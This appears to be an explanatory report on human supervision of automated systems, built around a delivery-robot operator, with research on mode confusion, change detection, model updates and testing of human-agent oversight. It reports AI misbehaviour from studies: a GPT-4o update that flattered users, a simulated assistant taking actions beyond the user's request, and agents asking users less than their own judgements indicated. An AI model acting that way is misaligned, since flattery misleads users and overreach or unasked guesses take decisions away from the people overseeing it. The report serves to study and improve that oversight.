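| Plan | Robot 7 takes Park Road | It will be 15 minutes late, and the customer may phone |
| Component | Robot 5 loses its rear camera | She can't tell it to reverse |
| Software or model | A new version treats locked gates differently | Her experience with the old version may mislead her |

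Some of these changes have no visible effect at first. A robot that loses one of its two position sensors drives exactly as before, but it will stop if the other fails, so the operator may want to keep it off the tram line. A new plan can also remove the reason for a decision she has already made. If she approved a route because it avoided a school at closing time, her approval shouldn't carry over to a route that passes the school. The software should tell her how the new plan differs from the old one, because she would struggle to find the difference in a full list of streets.

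Anthropic's switch to automated checks in its coding agent also changed the division of labour between user and software. A user who missed the announcement could see no approval prompts and assume that the agent had tried nothing risky.

### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how automation responds to commands and events. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another. Sarter and Woods explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that early research on such errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which reacted only to what the user did. A cockpit computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or the pilot's settings would make it fly too slowly, so pilots can make a mode error by doing nothing.

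Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Most managed routine tasks such as changing the route. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power, because it otherwise pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know why it was needed.

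The pilots were only describing the manoeuvre, so in a real aircraft the moving throttles might have alerted some of them. But a few who got it wrong could explain the active modes correctly in the debriefing. These pilots knew the facts but failed to apply them, so teaching them the same facts again might not have helped.

An accident at Bangalore in 1990 shows how an ordinary action can trigger an unexpected mode. Sarter and Woods reconstruct it this way:

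1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the pilot had set earlier, so the automation switched to a mode for levelling off there.
2. The pilot set a lower altitude. Normally he would also have had to pull the knob to start this kind of descent.
3. In the levelling-off mode, setting a lower altitude was enough to activate a mode called "open descent".
4. In open descent, the engines went to idle, and the automation kept up the speed by descending steeply. It ignored any altitude limits programmed for the route.
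5. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The aircraft crashed short of the runway.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close he was to the earlier altitude, so he would not have expected a mode change or had any particular reason to check the mode display.

The delivery software could lead the operator into a similar mistake. Suppose the operator taps a new address on the map, and a robot in one mode finishes its current delivery first, while a robot in another mode leaves at once with the parcel undelivered. The designer could give the two commands separate buttons. The software could also confirm the effect of each command, for example with "Robot 3 is leaving now. Parcel not delivered."

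Sarter and Woods' first remedy is to have fewer and simpler modes. Where the work requires many, they suggest displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. They also suggest signaling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots are often busy looking at other things. Each mode should also look different. In one cockpit, a descent rate of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost identical on the display where pilots entered them. Sarter and Woods had not tested these remedies, and they wrote that research had barely begun to support practical advice.

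### Why operators miss changes on a screen

Showing a change on a screen does not ensure that the operator notices it. During the simulated flights, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the signal's symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

People often fail to detect even large changes to a scene if their attention is elsewhere for a moment, which psychologists call change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) tested this with a naval display of only eight objects. In nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed. In 15% of trials, they chose wrongly three times and then did no better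 than guessing.

Changes are harder to notice when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people watching a military map detected a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when it happened with two others. They detected all three changes only 37% of the time. They also noticed an icon appearing more often than an icon disappearing. An operator can therefore easily miss a robot vanishing from the map when it loses its connection, so its icon should stay on the map with a mark through it.

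The army psychologist Paula Durlach reported that detection fell below 50% when an icon changed just as people finished another task. The end of a task is a good time to send the operator a message, but a map change at that moment is easy to miss without one. If robot 5's icon turns amber just as she presses "send route" for robot 3, she may never see the change. The icon should stay marked until she selects it.

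### Change histories

A change history lists what has happened, so the operator doesn't have to compare the screen with her memory of it. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes two experiments with a table called CHEX (Change History Explicit). Each row gave the time, the aircraft and the type of change. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, and users could sort the rows by aircraft or type.

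In the first experiment, published in 2003, students watched a simulated airspace with 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes. Sometimes they had to catch up after a minute of mental arithmetic. Students with an ordinary display identified only 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability dropped by 26% after they tried the task. A plain table without links to the map helped. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft didn't help further, perhaps because the circles all looked alike and cluttered the map. On the crowded display, CHEX users were 80% faster than those with the ordinary display and 40% faster than those with the circles.

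The second experiment tested the appealing idea of a replay, which showed the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed:

| Display | Significant changes detected |
|---|---|
| Current situation only | 60% |
| Replay | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | Almost 80% |
| CHEX | 100% |

A replay makes the operator search for the changes again, at higher speed. These results are strong evidence for listing changes explicitly, but the students' main job was to find changes, while the delivery operator also has to answer customers and steer robots.

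Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a different aid on people with more to do. Nine students supervised four simulated aircraft and changed their routes when necessary. They left six times in 35 minutes, for about two minutes each time, to do a task in the next room. Six of the nine had a timeline with an icon for each event, and could select an icon to see the map as it had been at that moment. Some could also play an animated sequence.

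Students with the aid detected 90% of events, compared with 75% for those without it, but with so few participants this difference is only suggestive. Students with the aid did not recover significantly faster overall. One test situation shows why a history can matter. A dangerous area had appeared on an aircraft's route and was drifting south, so the better detour was to the north, but someone who saw only the current map could not have known about the drift.

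The students relied on icons for targets and dangerous areas, which were directly relevant to their mission. They used the aircraft status icons only to fill in the researchers' event report, and several found the timeline cluttered. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events that relate to the operator's goals.

Their next version of the timeline followed that advice and had four rows of critical events. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) reports a test in which 12 people directed a simulated team of aircraft operators protecting a convoy. The timeline improved decisions, especially in complex situations, but participants with military training tended to resume work much more slowly when they had it. *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, from the University of Waterloo, reports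 that a later study of an interactive timeline, published in 2014, found that people recovered faster and more accurately. A history of events can evidently help, but an operator returning from an interruption may not have time to read it.

### A summary for the returning operator

The software can save her some of that time by summarising the history. To prepare a return summary, it could follow these steps:

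1. Save the state of every robot when the operator turns to something else: its mode, plan, working parts and software version.
2. When she returns, compare the saved state with the current one. If robot 1 lost its connection and regained it, the net change is zero.
3. Combine changes that have one cause, such as six robots slowing down in the rain.
4. Put anything that needs her decision at the top, with its deadline.
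5. Add what else has changed and why, then say what she can ignore.

After a 12-minute phone call, the summary might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Needs you | Robot 4: locked gate. Answer within 3 minutes or it moves on. |
| Changed | Robot 7 is on Park Road and will be 15 minutes late. Robots 2, 6 and 9 are at half speed. |
| Why | Robot 7 has a wheel fault. The others are in heavy rain. |
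| Ignore | Robots 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 are on plan. |

The summary's order lets the operator answer robot 4 before she reads the rest. Without the last line, she might check the other five robots herself. It is also the riskiest line, because she relies on it instead of looking. The software should include a robot there only if it has current data from that robot. If robot 8 has been out of contact for five minutes, the summary should include that.

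Step 2 needs an exception for changes that reversed themselves but left something for the operator to do. If robot 1 missed a customer's message while it was offline, the message still needs attention after the robot reconnects. Each line should also link to the robot's full history and its position on the map, since a summary can leave out the detail that explains a problem.

The summary should cover every change since the operator last saw each robot's state, even if she never left her desk. After an hour of steering robot 3 by hand, she may know as little about robot 8 as if she had been at lunch. The same method works at a change of shift, except that the incoming operator also needs to know about unusual conditions that have not changed, such as a camera that failed yesterday and so won't appear in a comparison with this morning.

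### Software and model updates

A display can announce a new mode by name, but the effects of a software update are harder to report because even its developers may not know all of them. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) describes a Tesla driver whose car swerved towards the median at high speed after an update to its driving software in 2023. Several other drivers reported similar problems and did not know what had changed.

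An update can reduce a human-AI team's performance even if it makes the automation more accurate. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with people who had learned from experience when to rely on an AI's advice. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* shows that the team's performance fell after an update in round 75 that contradicted what the people had learned.

The delivery operator could have the same problem. Suppose the old software fails in 100 of 1,000 deliveries, all 100 failures happen in courtyards, and she has learned to check every courtyard delivery.

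| Failures per 1,000 deliveries | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| In courtyards, where she checks | 100 | 30 |
| Elsewhere, where she doesn't check | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The new version fails less often, but 40 failures now go unnoticed, up from none. The usual measure of this problem is

compatibility = tasks that both versions get right / tasks that the old version gets right

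Here it is 860 / 900, or about 96%. According to Microsoft, developers can sometimes make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy. If the loss would be too great, they need to explain to users how the model has changed.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that a team's performance eventually returns to its earlier level as users learn how the new version behaves. The paper is about medicine, where a doctor could enter the same findings before and after an update and get two different diagnoses. Mistakes during the relearning period could injure patients.

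Users can't start relearning a system until they know it has changed, and they may not notice the change themselves. Mohanty and colleagues had 252 people search for matches to old photographs with one of two face recognition models, chosen at random for each of eight searches. The newer model was much more accurate and returned an average of 20 results, compared with 378 for the older one. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases when the model had changed and in 62% of cases when it hadn't, so a reported change was not evidence of a real one.

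Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate, without knowing which one they were using. They had only eight searches to learn from, and nearly all of the photographs were different. Someone who has used a system for months may notice more, particularly if its manner changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It also said its measurements had looked good, although some testers felt something was slightly off.

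People can easily see flattery in a chat, but they may not notice a change in an unattended agent until something breaks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of code written by several versions of Claude. One version answered in JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A person could adjust to either, but a program that expects the old format might fail. With one model, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper describes as a possible sign of unannounced changes to the service. A single failure could also be chance, because a language model's output varies between runs, but it is still a reason to repeat important tests regularly, not only when the supplier announces a new version.

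*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence, or how far its answers or internal states had shifted between versions, could predict which tasks an update would break. None of these signals worked universally. For now, the delivery company has to run the new version on recorded situations that the old version handled correctly, and list the ones the new version gets wrong. If it handles all of 300 typical situations correctly, the true rate of new failures could still be as high as about 1%.

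The update notice can include those results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports a study of 225 people who worked with an AI on three kinds of task. Some of them received descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions significantly improved the team's results, because people corrected more of the AI's failures and relied on it more when it was more accurate than they were. The study suggests what update notices should contain, though it didn't test them. "Navigation is better in courtyards but worse at temporary steps, so check routes past building sites" would show the delivery operator where to move her attention, whereas "Improved navigation" would not help her.

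She should get this notice before her shift, and robots should not update during a delivery or while she is answering their questions. The company could limit the harm from a bad update by giving the new version to two robots first. But she would then have to remember which robots behave differently, so their icons should show the version until all ten match. The company should also keep the old version ready to restore, unless the update fixes a security flaw that makes going back more dangerous.

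### What to announce, log or leave out

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) is good evidence against reporting every change in order to prevent missed ones. It added a copy of the CHEX table to a naval simulation in which 51 students also had to classify aircraft and defend a ship. The table listed all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, only eight of which were critical.

| Measure | With the table | Without it |
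|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 14.9% | 13.2% |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.3 |

When students had the table, their mental load was higher and attacking aircraft hit the ship more often, both by statistically significant margins. The difference in missed changes was not significant. Students looked at the table only about 2% of the time, yet they more often looked at a changed aircraft or its table entry without registering the change. The table helped only in a second experiment, where the students' only task was to find changes. Nobody tested a table with just the eight critical changes, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from the clutter and how much from having one more thing to watch.

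A designer can decide whether to announce a change by estimating what would happen if the operator didn't know about it. An announcement is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that she will act on her outdated belief, L is the resulting loss and c is the cost of the message to her. If a message costs her the equivalent of one minute, the rule gives these results:

| Change | p | L | p × L | Treatment |
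|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 5 can't reverse | 30% | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | Announce |
| Robot 7 takes a route one street longer | 2% | 10 minutes | 0.2 minutes | Log |
| Robot 3's arrival time moves by 20 seconds | 0% | – | 0 | Leave out |

An announcement can wait for a breakpoint or the next return summary, as long as it arrives before the operator is likely to act on her outdated belief. The log is for changes she may need to know about later, for example to explain a late parcel to a customer. Changes that are neither announced nor logged can go into a separate technical record for engineers.

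Small changes can add up to a substantive one. If robot 3's arrival time slips 45 times by 20 seconds each, the robot will be 15 minutes late, although no single delay was worth reporting. The software should therefore compare each new state with the last state the operator knew about, rather than with the previous reading.

A change in who controls a robot, or in what the operator's commands do, should be announced even if the estimate of p is low. Before Bangalore, a designer would probably have judged it unlikely that a pilot would set a lower altitude just when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier, and then fail to notice the result. The operator can't check for this kind of error unless she suspects it, and her next command may make it worse. If she caused the change herself, a brief confirmation beside the button she pressed is enough, because she is already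 looking there.

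## Testing the whole arrangement

Even if the workload estimate, the rules for asking and the robots' fallbacks each pass their own tests, the operator may still miss a warning when a storm stops six robots while she is on the phone. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for US military testers, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its members alone. The company therefore has to test people and robots together. It can start with the cheapest steps, a design review and a queue simulation, then move on to trials with real operators, staged failures and monitoring in service.

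### Reviewing the design

Reviewers compare the design with the requirements engineers tailored for it. MITRE's guide includes an interview for this purpose. Operators rate the system high, medium or low on each of several qualities, such as observability and directing attention, then describe what it does well and what it should do better. At the end, they choose the three that matter most for their system.

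McDermott and colleagues wrote the interview as a questionnaire and tried it in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several uncrewed military vehicles. The first few answers were useful, but later ones became shorter and less useful. They now recommend asking the questions aloud, which also lets the interviewer follow up on interesting answers.

In the pilot, operators could see how far the software had got in planning a "play", a ready-made task for a group of vehicles, and could quickly pause or cancel one. But some plays started by themselves without a stated reason, so operators had to investigate why they had appeared in the list. Vehicles with failed sensors also carried on until the operator noticed and stepped in.

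An engineer could have found both faults by checking the design against the guide, which requires automation to explain the context of its actions and direct attention to malfunctions. The guide also requires automation to keep itself safe when the operator is absent. For each message a delivery robot sends, reviewers could ask what the robot does if nobody reads it. Interviews reveal only problems that people have experienced or can imagine, and they don't show how often those problems occur.

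### Simulating the queue

With ten robots that each run for 20 minutes between requests, the mean wait is 1.7 minutes. A question about a locked gate can wait three minutes, but under the same assumptions, 22% of requests wait longer than that, and 5% wait longer than about seven minutes.

A simulation should first reproduce such figures to show that the program works. The designer can then replace the simple assumptions with recorded phone calls, real answer times, message deadlines and robots that block each other. To find out how much spare capacity the operator has, the designer can add robots or heavier rain until too many requests expire.

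The company should rerun the simulation whenever the fleet grows. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before they caused a backlog in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman saw an "operational management failure" there rather than a software failure in the cars. Testing one car at a time would not have exposed that failure.

### What to measure in trials with operators

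In the trials, operators supervise the robots while they do the rest of their job, including phone calls and incident reports. Wojton and colleagues warn against judging only the mission's result, because a person or a machine can do badly while the team still succeeds. Every other measure has gaps too:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Parcels delivered on time | Near accidents that ended well |
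| 95th percentile of response time | Requests that nobody answered, unless testers count them as slow |
| Missed and late interventions | Problems that neither the operator nor the testers noticed |
| Requests that expired | Robots that guessed when they should have asked |
| Time to resume the previous task | Mistakes she makes after resuming |
| Answers to questions about the situation | Whether she acts on what she knows |
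| Planted errors that she rejects | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Self-rated workload | Work that she never noticed |

Estimating high percentiles takes many observations. With 20 responses, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the slowest 5%. It takes 59 responses to bring that chance below 5%.

An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much work it makes for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

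Self-rated workload doesn't always match performance. An operator may miss several warnings and still report an easy shift, or catch them all and feel exhausted. *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 5* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025) reanalysed control-room experiments for the US nuclear regulator. Both students and former plant operators rated their workload lower than physiological measures indicated. Those measures are imperfect too, so the mismatch doesn't show which was right. But it is a reason to treat ratings, such as NASA-TLX scores, as evidence of how the work feels and to judge safety by what operators catch and miss. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) found that measures of the human side of human-machine teams rely heavily on subjective assessment.

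### Asking what the operator knows

The best-tested way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the screens and ask questions with right answers. They could ask the delivery operator which robots have stopped, why robot 7 is slow and which robot will need her next.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM, in which people answer questions while the work continues, was 64%. SPAM lets people put off a question until they have time, so it tends to sample their calmer moments. It harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15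 studies, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT, although other reviews found SAGAT's freezes intrusive.

Operators' ratings of their own situation awareness mostly didn't match their results on these tests, probably because the ratings reflect confidence and workload. Good performance isn't a reliable substitute for the tests either, since an operator can approve the right detour without knowing why the robot needed it.

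Testers can't pause real traffic, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that interruptions make SAGAT difficult to use there. In the delivery office, a tester could pose as a customer, phone the operator and ask when a parcel will arrive. Answering such questions is part of the operator's normal work, and the tester can check her answer against the robot's data.

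### Planting errors

Testers mix bad requests in with good ones to find out whether operators check what they approve. For example, a robot might propose a route that includes a flight of steps. The software must block the action even if the operator approves it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

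In 65 of the 71 cases, operators did more than run the compulsory check, but often the extra check could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

Activity was also a misleading sign of care. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks whose defects they fixed, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others, but they spent less of that time typing. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably. A company that judged its reviewers by clicks or sensor readings could easily reward those who miss defects.

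*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when prompted | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
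| A model allows some actions, and the user decides the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model removed eight harmless requests and left all seven excessive ones, but people approved slightly more of the excessive requests. This counts against the assumption that operators judge each request better when they see fewer. However, participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so the study could not measure the fatigue that builds up over 200 requests. Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how much protection an arrangement provides.

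Some of Yan's planted actions were arguably welcome. For example, 88% of the people who approved each action individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Testers should plant only errors that any competent operator would reject. They also need to count the good requests an operator rejects, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Reviewers can get faster without getting more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new interface for checking a web-browsing agent's answers. The participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

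### Scoring an agent's questions

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its performance. Suppose the instructions for a task leave out five facts the agent needs. One agent asks five questions and gets all five facts. Another also asks five, but four are about things it didn't need to know. A third asks nothing and guesses. If we only count questions, the first two agents look equal and the third looks like the least trouble.

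Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score questions with two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = missing facts obtained / all missing facts

They combine the two into

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first agent scores 100%, the second 20% and the third 0%. An agent that asked 50 questions to obtain four of the five facts would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, and would score 14.5%.

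Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models on the benchmark's database tasks, solved 91% of them with full information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. Its Ask-F1 was 57.5%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Ask-F1 does not account for timing, and it weights every missing fact equally, although a wrong address matters more when delivering medicine than when delivering socks. Testers should therefore report precision and recall separately for high-stakes questions, along with the operator's response times.

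Testers should observe what an agent does, because its actions can differ from its stated judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions, then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models carried out with simulated tools. While carrying out the tasks, all ten asked the user less often than their own judgements had suggested. One model chose asking 47.5% of the time as a judge but only 4.2% of the time as an agent.

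Pochampally also used pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one important feature, such as moving a file to the bin or deleting it permanently. A crude keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision differed between the two scenarios in only 9 of 48 pairs. The delivery company could build similar pairs, such as the same detour with and without a tram line, and check that the robot asks only when it should.

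### Staging what a normal day does not supply

Months may pass without the events that matter most, so testers have to create them, with somebody at a stop button.

| Event | How to stage it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many robots ask at once | Stop all ten within a minute while customers call | Where the robots wait, and whether she gets the most urgent request first |
| Silent failure | Freeze one robot's camera image on a closed course | Whether anything detects it, and how soon |
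| Absent operator | Have her leave without logging out | Whether each robot reaches a safe place and somebody else gets the alert |
| Emergency after a quiet spell | Stage a fault after an hour without requests | How much slower she is than in a busy hour |

The quiet spell should last longer than half an hour, because people in the experiments Bainbridge cited could not keep up effective visual attention beyond that. Even a short run of success may matter. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that a test with a fault every ten minutes will make operators look more alert than they are.

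Surprise also wears off. Drivers respond about one second faster the next time they take over, so testers should analyse each operator's first emergency separately. Operators should know that staged events will happen, but not when.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company claims that its robots fail to warn of an approaching limit less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% at 299 trials. For any claimed miss rate p, the number of trials without a miss must be at least

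n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed without a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim. It must choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad system to pass. Even robots with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time.

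Repeated trials in one place count for less. If testers run 30 trials on each of ten streets, and results from the same street have a correlation of 0.1, then

effective trials = 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

No misses in 77 trials supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 4%. Testing on more streets, with fewer trials on each, would give stronger evidence for the same effort.

Zero misses is an unrealistic target for people who review requests, so the company should estimate their miss rate instead. A full test plan might look like this:

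| Step | Size | Reason to stop and redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Interviews with five operators | A serious fault that no message would report |
| Queue simulation | 1,000 shifts, including 50 with storms | More than 5% of urgent requests expire |
| Warning trials | 299 staged limits on many streets | Any missed warning |
| Operator trials | 20 operators, 15 planted errors each | They approve more than a fifth of the errors |
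| Staged failures | Each of the four events once per operator | Any robot stays in a dangerous place |

If the operators approve 60 of the 300 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% range of about 15% to 25%. The real uncertainty is larger because some operators are more careful than others. The staged failures give even weaker evidence, since 20 successful runs of one event are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Staged failures are more useful for finding design faults than for showing that the failure rate is low.

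### From students and simulators to the real job

Students are easier to recruit than trained operators, and some results from students also apply to operators. In Dickerson and Hughes Green's reanalysis, both students and operators needed repeated attempts to work controls on a touchscreen, generally more often near its top and bottom edges. Testing with students could have revealed that fault before any operator used the screen. One review in Moens and colleagues' analysis found that SAGAT was equally sensitive regardless of participants' experience, which supports using students to compare two displays.

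Absolute performance carries over less well. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience can also change how people use an aid. For example, participants with military training resumed work much more slowly when they had a timeline. The company can test students to choose between designs, but it needs to test its own operators to set deadlines and staffing.

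Simulators have to reproduce whatever makes the job difficult. Under US nuclear guidance, a test simulator should send information with the same delays as the real plant. A robot simulator that showed the camera picture without delay would make remote steering look easier than it is.

Many evaluations of AI agents leave out the person. In HiL-Bench, a language model answers the agent's questions, immediately and without tiring. In DelegationBench, the agent gets an automatic "yes". A script answered the agents in Wang, Liu and Wang's supplier tasks. The studies by Dissanayake, Yan and Grunde-McLaughlin used real people, although Yan's assistant followed a script. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants complete eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent on manipulative websites, without telling them what the study was about.

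These tests were short and mostly had people oversee one task at a time, so they don't show how well someone supervises ten agents at the end of a shift. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm did run three tasks at once, but only in an hour-long session. Ten of their 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets ended with a wrong answer.

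### Monitoring in service

Operators may miss more errors at work than in a trial, because real errors are rarer than planted ones. In Dissanayake's and Yan's studies, planted errors made up a third or more of the actions. The company can check by continuing to plant errors at a low rate after the trial. An operator who answers 240 requests a day could get two with planted errors, which would take her about three minutes. Ten operators would produce 400 results in a month of 20 working days. Operators should know that errors are being planted, and the company should use the results to improve the system, not to rank staff.

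The software should also keep recording slow responses, expired requests and fallbacks, and compare them with the trial results. A software update, a new district or a change in shifts is a reason to repeat the relevant tests. If the robots' warnings are timed on the assumption that the operator responds within four minutes in 95% of cases, and the records show that she now needs six, the company has to send warnings two minutes earlier or give her fewer robots.
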